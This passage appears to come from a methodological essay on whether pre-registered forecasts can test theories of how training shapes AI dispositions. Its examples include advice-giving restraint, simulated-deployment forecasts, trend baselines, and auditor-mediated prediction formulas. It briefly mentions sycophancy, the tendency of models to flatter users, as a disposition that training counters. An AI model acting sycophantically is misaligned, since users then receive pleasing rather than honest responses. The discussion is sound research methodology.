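*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) comes closer to testing a law of training. It proposes that rewarding helpfulness makes models too eager to give advice when a user needs sympathy. It derives 11 forecasts from this hypothesis about models expected later in 2026, and gives a result that would refute each one. For example, it predicts that restraint in giving advice will keep declining in models trained this way, but will recover in models explicitly trained against sycophancy.

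The second of these forecasts is a problem for the reply, because outsiders can check the forecast only if they know which models had such training. If a new model's restraint doesn't recover, a defender of the theory can say that the developer must have done too little of that training. The researchers also registered their forecasts only internally, so readers have to trust them about the date.

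An accurate forecast may not support a theory of training, because it may come from studying the finished model. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes forecasts of how GPT-5.4 Thinking would behave in real use, which the researchers made by simulating deployment with the finished model. They registered the forecasts before the release and revised them after it but before looking at the outcomes. Ruan and colleagues' forecasts from benchmark scores also rely on tests of finished models.

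A law of training also has to predict better than simple forecasts, such as that the next version will behave like the last one or continue the trend. In the invented example, every explanation predicts 88% for a fifth version that follows the pattern, so a correct forecast would support all of them equally. Their predictions differ only if the company departs from the pattern. If it built a model with 10 trillion weights but kept to 200,000 pairs, the explanation based on size would still predict 88%, while the one based on pairs would predict 82%. Outsiders could use the result to choose between these explanations only if the company disclosed what it had changed.

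The reply therefore works best for laws based on publicly known features of training. McCoy and colleagues predicted that models would do better when the answer was likely than when it was unlikely, and they needed to know only that the models had learned to predict text. The reply works poorly for laws about how strong a disposition results from a given amount of a certain kind of training.

Outsiders could test laws of that kind with limited help from a company. Before a model's release, a researcher would publish a formula instead of a single predicted number. Someone with access to the training records would then enter the secret values and report the resulting prediction, which anyone could compare with the new model's behavior. The company would have to let a trusted person see its records, but it wouldn't have to publish them.
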